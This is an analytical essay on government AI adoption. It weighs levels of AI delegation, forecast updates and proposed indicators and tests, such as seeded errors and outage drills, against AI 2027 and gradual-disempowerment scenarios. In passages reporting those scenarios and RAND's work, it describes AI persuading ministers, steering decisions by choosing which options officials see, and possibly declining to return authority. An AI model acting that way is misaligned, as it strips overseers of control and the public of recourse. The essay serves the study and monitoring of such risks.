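Governments have recently begun offering AI services to the public as well as to their own staff. On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions using more than 29,000 official websites. Britain had opened a similar service, GOV.UK Chat, to the public in May. Both are at level 1, because they tell people about benefits and passports without deciding who gets them. According to an opinion article in Geo News, *The state's new operating system* (2026), the US government plans to accept benefit applications through America.gov from early 2027 and most passport applications by the end of that year. Accepting applications through the site would not by itself mean that AI decides them.

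Advice can still affect what people receive, since someone wrongly told that she doesn't qualify may never apply. The article reports that on launch day, the Associated Press saw the chatbot change its answers to politically sensitive questions within moments and then decline to answer some of them. The number of websites indicates how much material the service can draw on, but not how many people act on its answers.

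The placements below are interpretations, because none of these sources uses the five levels.

| Level | Uses on record since 2023 | What the figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI informs | America.gov, GOV.UK Chat, staff searches and summaries | Whether people check the answers |
| 2. AI drafts | Pentagon reports to Congress, first drafts of letters and briefings | How much officials change |
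| 3. AI recommends and a human signs | DOGE's screening of grants; a US prison system, still in development, to assess inmates and assign security levels | How often people reject the advice |
| 4 or 5. AI decides | Possibly a security tool at Veterans Affairs with "automated enforcement", which appears to act on computer networks | How many automated actions affect a person's rights |

Counts of government AI use can miss systems at the top of the scale. Germany's automatic tax assessments and Estonia's payment orders have legal force and affect far more people than most pilots do, but a count can leave them out because they run mainly on fixed rules. Consequential uses can also be missed for other reasons, as the DOGE case shows. Rogelberg reported that court documents revealed DOGE had used ChatGPT to flag federal grants connected with diversity programmes, and had cancelled a museum's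 $350,000 grant for new heating and air conditioning. People made the decision to cancel, but finding out how far they relied on the AI would require the individual files.

Official inventories don't record how much each AI system is used or how often people overrule it. OMB's form for 2025 covers what problem a system is meant to solve, who built it, what it produces and, for deployed high-impact uses, whether people can appeal. It has no field for how many cases the system handled, how many recommendations officials rejected or how many appeals succeeded, so a tool counts as one use whether it has settled ten claims or ten million.

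Some evidence of how governments use AI may not survive. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) set out when agencies have to treat material from AI systems as federal records. Will (2026) reported in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that the retention rules don't cover AI an official uses for "personal convenience". Suppose an official asks a chatbot whether to approve a grant, follows its advice and writes the reasons herself. If her agency treats the chat as a personal convenience, the file may contain only her reasons. A system that sends out refusals automatically would be much easier to count, because it has to record each case to work.

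## Do the scenarios' dates fit the adoption record?

Most recorded government use of AI still consists of staff looking things up and writing drafts with it. The race ending of *AI 2027* has AI running nearly everything in practice by 2029. Whether that date is realistic depends on when AI could do the work, when governments get access to it, and when they let it decide. Access requires contracts, security approval and connections to governments' own files. Governments could let AI decide openly, at level 4 or 5, or by having officials sign off on its decisions without thinking about them.

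The date when software can do a task and the date when a government lets it decide can be decades apart. German tax offices had plenty of computers that could calculate a tax bill long before 2017, when the law first let software issue an assessment on its own. Governments can also delegate too early. The Australian government let software raise welfare debts before it had software that could determine whether people owed them.

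### Which clock each scenario dates

The forecasts published alongside *AI 2027* are mostly about AI capabilities. The *Timelines Forecast* predicts when the leading company will develop a "superhuman coder" for internal use, meaning AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. A company could have such a system for months before any ministry saw it. In the scenario, cabinet members get Agent-5 about a month after the company does.

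| Scenario | Capability | Access | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Dated month by month, partly from measured trends | Taken for granted | Dated from late 2027 to 2029, without a supporting forecast |
| *Plan A* | Set by treaty: top-expert level around 2035, superintelligence in 2040 | Taken for granted | About 2040, once researchers are nearly certain the AI is aligned |
| *AI and Leviathan* | Strong enough to overwhelm regulators in the early 2030s | Too slow in most of the US government | Mostly outside the state |
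| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No date | No date | No date, though the pressure comes "soon" |

*Plan A* delays handing decisions to AI until about five years after the systems are capable of making them, so that people have time to check the systems. In *AI 2027*, the gap is a matter of weeks.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the scenario's own lead writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found that the quantities they could measure moved, on average, at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025.

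Individual results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, *AI 2027* predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, by contrast, reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the writers averaged by category to stop these from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75%.

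In July 2026 they raised their estimate to about 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%, depending on the choice of metrics and how they are averaged.

The two posts discuss no measure of government use of AI. *AI 2027* has little on this to grade, because its first dated step for the US government is a set of new defence contracts in late 2026. The Pentagon had 1.5 million people using commercial AI tools by June 2026, so the real government may well be ahead of the fictional one in giving staff access. But the scenario doesn't predict a number of users, so nobody can calculate how fast adoption is moving relative to it.

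The predictions closest to politics did worse than the technical ones. The August post names how much AI is on people's minds as the scenario's biggest error, because the survey used to measure it showed no progress, though the writers suspect they chose a poor measure. The Chinese government also does not appear to have merged the country's AI projects or given them priority access to computing power, as it does in the story's mid-2026 chapter. Two misses are a small sample, and neither is about letting AI decide anything, but they are a good reason not to apply the 70–90% figure to the dates on which ministers hand over power.

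### Forecasts that moved out, then in

The scenario's writers publish separate forecasts of AI capability, which combine a mathematical model with judgement, as the AI Futures Project explains in *AI Futures Model* (2025). The forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier during 2026.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
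| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the April change came mainly from faster progress on long coding tasks. In August the dates barely moved, but the group added a simpler method that shows how sensitive they are. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation of coding would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The wait is then

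5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months,

which ends in about May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested, it ends in late 2027.

The large change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a speedup that put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% in even the group's most aggressive forecast. The group now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. All these dates assume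 that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the group moved too far. Anthropic may have given its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration. In informal polls, its staff said AI made them up to 12 times faster, but even a sevenfold gain would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Answers from OpenAI's researchers imply a gain of about 1.3 times.

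His other objection matters more for government. METR's evidence concerns AI that speeds up AI research, and building AI that can do every other expert task may require data from outside the laboratory. A company can test an idea about training models in its own data centre, but the files that show how a good official weighs a disability claim are confidential, and the right answer is often disputed. AI could transform AI research in 2027 and still take years to become reliable at deciding such claims.

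People who expected fast progress have nevertheless been more accurate recently. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. Heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Todd's comparison covers what AI can do, but not how society responds. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) on that question, experts and superforecasters gave very different chances for each of four extreme societal events.

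### How long from 0.1% to half

Nobody publishes a forecast of how much governments will delegate to AI, but a simple calculation shows what the scenarios require. Suppose AI makes 0.1% of a government's consequential decisions at level 4 or above, where a consequential decision is one that affects someone's rights, income or safety. The 0.1% figure is invented because official inventories don't count decisions.

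New technologies tend to spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of people to reach. The odds are a convenient way to describe this. If AI makes a share p of the decisions, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a share of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999, and a share of half means odds of 1 to 1. If the odds multiply by r every year, the time to reach half is

t = log(999) / log(r).

This takes about ten years if the odds double yearly, and three if they rise tenfold yearly. This table shows how the number of years to reach half also depends on the starting figure.

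| Share at the start | Odds grow 17% a year | Odds grow 70% a year | Odds double yearly | Odds rise tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 44 | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 59 | 17 | 13 | 4 |

The two slower rates come from real cases. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David reported that electric motors' share of the mechanical power in American factories rose from about 5% in 1899 to just over half in 1919, so the odds (the electric share divided by the rest) grew 17% a year. The 70% is roughly how fast the odds that an American public employee uses AI at work grew each year between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. Using a chatbot a few times a year is far easier than letting software refuse claims, so it would be surprising if delegation had spread faster.

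*AI 2027* needs much higher rates. Starting from 0.1% at the end of 2026, the odds would have to rise tenfold every year to reach half by the end of 2029, or a hundredfold every year to reach it by the middle of 2028, when Agent-5 is managing the economic transition. The rate of delegation matters more than recent changes in capability forecasts. If the odds rise tenfold each year instead of doubling, the halfway point comes seven years earlier, while Kokotajlo's forecasts for AI research moved by perhaps two years.

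A steady rate is an assumption. Laws could impose a ceiling. If 60% of consequential decisions involved discretion and every country copied Germany's restriction on automating those, AI would never openly make half of all consequential decisions. Growth could also speed up. If the ratio of AI-made decisions to all others doubled in the first year, then rose fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold in the next three, AI would make half the decisions after four years, instead of the ten it would take with yearly doubling. AI would make 0.2% of the decisions on either path after one year, and the two shares would differ by less than half a percentage point after two. With yearly doubling, AI would still make only 3% after five years. Low delegation today is therefore compatible with almost any of these futures.

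### The case for decades

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published two weeks after *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and people deciding to adopt them, and argue that each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. They expect the large economic and social effects to take decades.

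Electric motors show why. A factory owner who replaced one steam engine with one electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the building around the work, which took new factories and managers who knew how to run them. Similarly, a ministry that buys a capable AI system has to rewrite its procedures, retrain or move its staff, decide who is liable for mistakes, and perhaps ask parliament for a new law.

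This argument is consistent with fast progress in the laboratory, because it never depended on models staying weak. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warned that anyone persuaded of their view by the disappointment might have misunderstood it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restated the position on the same day as the November forecasts. They take AI's potential seriously but expect organisations to limit the pace of change more than capabilities do. Their example is medicine, where AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They also report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents, and take this as a sign that agents do much better on tasks with easily checked answers.

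In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows for one large exception, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI improving itself. If the November forecasts are right, that could happen in 2027. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people will stay in control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of their jobs. This claim is separate from slow adoption and needs its own evidence. An official whose whole job is to control AI still has very little control with only 67 seconds to approve each case.

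### The case that capable AI spreads itself

The opposing argument is that capable AI could do much of the work that made earlier technologies slow to spread. It could help to reorganize a ministry, whereas electricity could not rearrange a factory. Suppose a benefits office keeps its records in a database from the 1990s. Contractors might take a year to connect ordinary software to it. A capable AI agent could read the screens as a clerk does, write the code to connect the systems, test it on old cases and train the staff.

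The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, reduces the dispute to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, including managing other AI. If it will, AI will also be able to do the work of installing AI. This explains why the two camps find so little middle ground, but it leaves out the authority of parliaments and courts. Even if an AI could write a perfect bill on automated benefits or win a lawsuit, it would still have to wait for a parliament to pass the bill or a court to hear the case.

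AI might shorten some of those waits by persuading the people involved. Agent-5 does this in *AI 2027*, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training could make chatbots considerably more persuasive. A minister who talks to an AI adviser every day could hear a good answer to every objection her officials raise. But opponents can use AI too. A union with a capable model could challenge a badly designed benefits system faster and more cheaply, so AI's persuasive and legal skill might just as easily slow delegation.

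### What 2026 supports

The 2026 evidence on access favours fast change. In the six months to June, the odds that someone at the Pentagon used commercial AI tools rose more than thirtyfold, far faster than in the fastest column of the table. Companies have also bought AI quickly. The AI Futures Project noted that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Few technologies have spread that fast, and none of the writers on slow diffusion explains well why governments and companies should take decades to obtain tools that are available through a web browser.

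Delegation looks more limited, as far as anyone has measured it. Only about a third of the uses in the American and New Zealand inventories were in full operation, and most of those supplied information or drafts. Even in programming, where the tools are most capable, people still check the work. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an Ars Technica report on a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because human review absorbed the gains. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, Lambert (2026) calls AI outside work "a rounding error in everyday life" and thinks the whole transformation could take a century.

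People usually cite the bottleneck in reviewing code as evidence for slow change. But the bottleneck could also lead to faster change, because the easiest way to remove it is to check less. The British government already plans to check less in major consultations, but there is no sign yet that many offices have done the same with casework.

The United Arab Emirates has set the only official date that can be compared with the scenarios. It aimed to move half of government operations to AI agents in two years, a target it has since softened. If agents ran 0.1% of operations at the start, the ratio of agent-run operations to the rest would have to grow about thirtyfold each year to meet the original target.

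### A few dozen people

Agency-wide adoption figures are a poor test of the political steps that *AI 2027* dates to the end of 2027. Those steps require only that cabinet members, leading legislators and senior commanders come to rely on an AI adviser. Fifty such people would be about one in 60,000 of the federal government's nearly three million employees, so a random survey of 10,000 staff would probably include none of them. They also wouldn't need a long procurement or a new law. The figures could still show benefits offices using AI mainly to draft letters even if the people who set benefits policy took all their advice from it.

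Slow uptake does count against the later events in *AI 2027*. Managing an economic transition, running the special economic zones and putting AI in charge of weapons would involve thousands of offices, suppliers and commanders, and the scenario allows about a year for all of it. Even a president who trusted an AI adviser completely would have to get its plans through departments whose records, contracts and staff were not ready for them. At least on these dates, a rapid takeover of the whole administration is less plausible than a long period in which AI shapes decisions at the top and human officials, who could refuse, carry them out.

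Slow adoption is even weaker evidence against Kulveit and colleagues, who give no dates. If delegation takes 40 years, as electrification nearly did, a state could still end up not needing its citizens. A slow change might even be harder to reverse, because the last officials who remembered how to do the work would have retired. Narayanan and Kapoor also allow for decades, so their timing is closer to that of Kulveit and colleagues than to that of *AI 2027*, but the two pairs disagree about whether people will still be in control at the end. More time helps a government that uses it to keep trained staff, write laws and test its systems. Rapid adoption by officials isn't enough to support an argument without dates either, because that would take evidence that AI is replacing people the state depends on.

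## Early signs that would confirm or count against the scenarios

Rapid uptake of AI could be a sign of an AI-run state or of ordinary digitisation, in which offices replace old software and people still make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues propose three political indicators that might help distinguish the two: how complex legislation is, how large a role AI plays in law, policy and security, and whether elections and other democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes. They concede that disempowerment is hard to detect, partly because nobody has an outside standard for judging how well a whole society serves its members.

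### Which indicators have a baseline

Legal complexity is the easiest sign to measure. In *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020), Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues studied the size and cross-references of federal statutes in the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. Both bodies of law grew a great deal, mainly because the welfare state expanded. These figures provide a baseline, but since the growth began long before language models could draft laws, further growth would be weak evidence of AI's influence. Kulveit and colleagues want to use complexity as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. A more direct test would be to give people a benefit rule and a short case, and count how many can work out without AI whether the claimant qualifies.

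Inventories show only part of AI's role in law, policy and security, because they count tools instead of decisions and the American one omits the armed forces. Clark (2025), in *Government Departments*, was asked in parliament whether AI was deciding individual cases at the Home Office and the Department for Work and Pensions, and replied that departments were responsible for their own adoption of AI. Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*, was asked a year later about a register of AI systems, and pointed to a growing set of published records on tools that significantly influence decisions or deal with the public. If every record gave the number of cases, Britain could begin to count the decisions that involve AI.

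Political scientists already track democratic mechanisms through the Varieties of Democracy project, which uses more than 450 indicators of matters such as media freedom and judicial independence, according to The Steady State's *Indicators Of Authoritarian Drift*. A country could score well on all of these while both main parties took their policies from the same AI adviser. Whether votes change policy is a separate question. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with federal policy on 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that average Americans had little independent influence, though other researchers dispute this. Because the baseline is disputed, a study in 2035 finding that voters have little influence would not by itself show that AI had reduced it.

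### What makes a sign informative

A good sign is likely if a country is becoming AI-run and unlikely if it is only digitising. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that AI will in effect make most of her country's consequential decisions within 20 years. (All the percentages in this example are invented.)

She learns that most government offices now draft their letters with AI. She would expect to see this 80% of the time if the country were becoming AI-run and 60% of the time if it were not. Her new estimate is

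(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 25%.

Now suppose she had learned instead that parliament had abolished the right to have a person reconsider a refused benefit. She would expect that 40% of the time in a country becoming AI-run, and 4% of the time otherwise. Her estimate would rise to

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.04) ≈ 71%.

Abolishing the right is rarer than AI-drafted letters in both kinds of country, but it is ten times as likely in one kind as in the other, while the letters are only a third more likely. An event can fit a scenario perfectly and still be weak evidence for it if it would probably have happened anyway.

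The analyst should also update her estimate when an expected sign doesn't appear. If parliament keeps the right to a human reviewer, it falls only from 20% to about 14%, because most paths to an AI-run state might not include abolishing that right. If offices don't even draft letters with AI, her estimate falls to 11%.

A strong sign is weaker evidence when the report of it might be false. If newspapers have a 10% chance of reporting the abolition when it hasn't happened, a headline alone should raise her estimate to about 46%, and she should look up the law before raising it to 71%. She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signs as strong as the abolition would raise her estimate from 20% to 96%, but if one staff cut causes both shorter reviews and fewer overrides, she should count them as one sign.

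### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Researchers have tried several study designs since 2025, but none yet provides a measurement for a state. The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), covers individuals. It used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude on whether they could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of the most common kind, false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher for relationships and health than for technical subjects.

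Among conversations with user feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed. Users also rated the moderate and severe cases more favorably than the average conversation, so satisfaction surveys may mislead governments that plan to judge AI services by them.

The study is hard to apply to a ministry because its definition doesn't count losing a skill as disempowering in itself. A driver with satellite navigation loses little by being unable to steer by the stars, but a state whose officials can no longer judge a claim has lost its means of taking the work back, even if every decision so far has been good. *I started with a workplace question*, a post about a small employee study, is more relevant to this problem. Daily AI users reported the strongest patterns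 on all four of its questions, which covered topics such as deferring to AI and struggling to do tasks without it. These results are self-reported, and nobody tested whether the users could do the tasks.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, found no widely accepted metric and propose tracking "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a question if they agree. On an appeals board of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a case, so there are ten possible winning groups of three, all human. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups consists entirely of people. If they take a third seat, none does, and the three AI systems can outvote the two remaining people.

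Moon and Boudreaux would measure how such groups are distributed, how small they are and who belongs to them. They identify an end state in which one smallest group decides everything. A human dictator would also produce that result, so who belongs to the group matters as much as its size.

AI can also gain influence without a board seat, by choosing which options the board sees. Boudreaux calls this the most subtle route in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). Counting board seats would not detect it. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux also suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks one system handles.

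Some other proposals are further from use. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues set out to build a combined index of who holds power over AI, modelled partly on indices of democracy. They completed the theoretical framework, the first of ten recommended steps. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares mathematical measures of power and requires a measure to distinguish steering outcomes from being lucky. One well-known measure fails this test because it gives a high score to someone who receives rewards whatever she does. A citizen with a generous AI-funded income and no say in policy would be in that position.

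Sahoo lists five proxies for institutions, including how long policy experts stay in their jobs and how often people challenge AI recommendations. Another, the ratio of human to AI decision time, is an unreliable sign. If an official takes 20 minutes over a claim and the AI's time falls from 60 seconds to 6, the ratio rises from 20 to 200 even though the official is as careful as before. Expert tenure is more promising, because an office that loses its experienced people will find it harder to overrule the AI.

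Others simply collect cases. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, by one of Kulveit's coauthors on the original paper, gathers warning signs and "rare glimmers of hope". Its first entry, under the heading "Governance By AI", is Albania's appointment of Diella, which turned out to hold no public powers. Such lists help identify cases to investigate, but they repeat the exaggerations in the announcements they rely on.

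### Tests an office can run

Most of the adoption figures don't distinguish uses of AI that give people more control from uses that take it away, an objection raised in *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*. For example, a programmer who lets AI write all the code may be getting what she wants. The post suggests testing overseers by sending them examples they should flag. Government offices could do this by deliberately planting errors. Few officials are known to take such tests, so a yearly result from even one large benefits office would be an advance.

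A commenter on the post pointed out that planted mistakes mostly resemble failures the testers already expect. They also reveal little about an official who notices a mistake but keeps quiet for fear of liability, or about an office that takes months to act on a warning. The test should therefore run until someone has corrected the decision, not stop when the official spots the problem.

An office can also run a drill in which it switches the AI off for a day. If it normally decides 2,000 claims a day and manages 600 without AI, a three-day outage leaves a backlog of 4,200, which is a nuisance. If the government fell out with its supplier and needed six months to install a replacement, the backlog would reach about 175,000, so the government's threat to cancel the contract would not be very convincing. The drill should leave databases and ordinary software running, because almost no modern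 office can work without computers, and failing without them would show only that the office had digitised.

Accidents have provided some rough evidence. Backspace Technologies' *Industry providers aimed to automate everything until the bots went down* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all stopped responding on 3 September 2026, Claude for nearly three hours. A department that had logged its output that day could have seen how well it worked without them. During the November cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, claimants could not get into their online accounts for days. The ministry moved 600 civil servants to the phone lines and said that regular payments continued, though some claimants reported late or missing money, according to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (2026). This was a general IT failure, not an AI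 one, but it shows that a fallback consists of several hundred people who know enough to help.

The American government came close to a much larger test. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of AI, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that most had to stop at once, but the Pentagon got six months because the technology was already embedded in military platforms. The Treasury, NASA and other agencies told FedScoop they had stopped or would stop, and some agencies switched to other suppliers. On 26 March a court issued a preliminary injunction against the order, and GSA (2026), the government's purchasing agency, announced it was restoring the products.

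The episode therefore tested dependence on one company rather than on AI in general. An office that can change models overnight may still be unable to work without any model. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes far longer.

### Laws and cabinet papers

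Laws that remove a required human decision are a good sign to watch because legislatures publish them, usually before they take effect. But some of these laws are part of ordinary digitisation. Germany's 2017 law on tax assessments let software apply rules that parliament had written, and Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened a general restriction on fully automated decisions while keeping a right to human intervention. Both are much weaker signs than the abolition in the example. A law would be stronger evidence if it covered decisions that need judgement and gave people no recourse to a human.

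Agencies can also drop human review by changing internal policy. The Revolving Door Project, an American campaign group critical of the Trump administration, writes that the Department of Transportation is considering whether some AI decisions need no human oversight. If the department names those decisions and removes the human reviewer, that will be evidence of delegation. Until then, the report is a reason to watch the department.

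Cabinet papers would be the best place to look for the kind of reliance on AI that *AI 2027* describes, if they recorded the AI's advice alongside the officials'. Britain normally opens its cabinet papers after 20 years, so historians could read those from December 2027 in about 2048. Auditors working in confidence could report much sooner how often ministers sided with the AI against their officials, without revealing the subjects discussed.

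### Which scenario a sign favours

A rise in unreviewed decisions could mean that a few people are in control or that nobody is. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the idea of gradual disempowerment is mainly useful for thinking about two other dangers, misaligned AI and the concentration of power, and that there is no equally plausible way for all humans to be disempowered without misalignment. If that is right, the important question about an automated office is who can change its instructions. The evidence points towards the coups that Davidson and colleagues fear if one leader can change them overnight, and towards a gradual loss of control by everyone if successive ministers try to change them and the office carries on as before.

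The table gives ten signs. The last three count against the scenarios.

| Sign | What to measure | Who could publish it | Present reading | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions issued without review | Share of decisions on rights or income at levels 4 and 5 | Departments, statistics offices | Not measured | Slow rise: gradual disempowerment. Half by 2029: *AI 2027* |
| Officials miss seeded errors | Share caught and corrected, year by year | Audit offices | Not measured | Falling share: gradual disempowerment |
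| Offices can't work through an AI outage | Output with AI off and other software on | Departments | Not measured | Falling output: gradual disempowerment |
| Laws remove a required human decision | Judgement-based decisions with no human review on request | Parliamentary libraries | No count | One by one: gradual disempowerment. Wholesale waivers: *AI 2027* |
| Wage taxes shrink | Share of tax revenue | OECD | Roughly 44% in 2023 | Large fall: gradual disempowerment |
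| Ministers follow AI over their officials | Disagreements logged in cabinet papers, and who prevailed | Cabinet offices, confidential auditors | Not measured | *AI 2027* |
| Few people command AI in the police and army | How many must approve the use of force or a change of instructions | Legislative committees, inspectors | Mostly secret | AI-enabled coup |
| Governments cancel systems or restore human review | Cases that return to people | Audit offices | Known examples, no count | Ordinary digitisation |
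| More appeals succeed | Appeals won, and similar cases reopened | Courts, tribunals | No count for AI decisions | Ordinary digitisation, if offices reopen cases |
| AI stays at levels 1 and 2 as it improves | Level of each type of decision, beside capability tests | Audit offices, researchers | True of most recorded use | Ordinary digitisation |

### Reading the signs against

The last three signs would show the kind of resistance that Jedlička finds missing from gradual scenarios. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. An office that fails to delegate because its database is too old has not made that decision. The strongest evidence against the scenarios would be an office that had a capable system, the money and the legal power to let the system decide, and still kept the decision with people.

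Cancelled systems are most useful as evidence against the scenarios when the decisions go back to people and stay with them for a few years. If a ministry replaces a clumsy system with a better one that decides more, both cancellations and delegation increase. Poland's scrapping of its job-centre profiling is some evidence against the scenarios, because a court and a civil liberties group had objected to it.

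A rise in successful appeals is even more ambiguous. Suppose an office refuses 100,000 claims a year. In one year 3% of those claimants appeal and a fifth of them win, for 600 successful appeals. Two years later 6% appeal and two-fifths of them win, for 2,400. The AI may have got worse, or claimants may have found better help. In either case the appeals system still works for those who use it. It becomes a real check on the AI if the office also looks for the same mistake among people who didn't appeal, as Australia eventually had to do with its welfare debts.

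If governments' use of AI stays at levels 1 and 2, that will count more strongly against the scenarios as time passes. In 2026, governments would probably use AI mostly for searching and drafting whether or not the scenarios are right. The probability is perhaps 90% if they are right and 97% if they are wrong, so seeing this pattern should lower a 20% belief in the scenarios only to about 19%. Suppose AI can do nearly all office work by 2031 and governments still use it mainly to search and draft. If the probability of such limited use is 20% under the scenarios and 80% otherwise, the same 20% belief should fall to about 6%.

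### Signs that would come too late

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control may go undetected until people have already given up their authority. Writing for RAND, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not get that authority back: AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and expensive.

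The share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages is a late sign, because it falls after employers have replaced workers, and full international figures take about two years to appear. By then, the citizens whose taxes the state no longer needs may also have lost the leverage to demand a remedy. If no one tests whether the AI systems that replace soldiers would refuse an illegal order until a real one is given, the result comes too late. An election whose winners find that they can't change anything is also a late sign, because voters have already used their main means of fixing the problem.

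Even good annual statistics would be too slow to track the events in *AI 2027*. The American inventory for 2025 came out in April 2026. On the same schedule, the 2027 inventory would appear in spring 2028, several months after people in the scenario lose their last plausible chance of control. For this scenario, monthly figures on a few offices would be more useful than a complete yearly count, as would a standing auditor with access to the cabinet's AI logs.

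Planted errors, outage drills, draft laws and the number of trainee caseworkers a ministry hires can all give warning while an office still has people who know the work. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which people can't recover their influence as an open research question, so nobody can say how low a score is too low. A department can still choose a limit in advance. It might decide, for example, that if officials catch fewer than half the planted errors two quarters running, it will halve the number of cases each of them has to sign until the score recovers.
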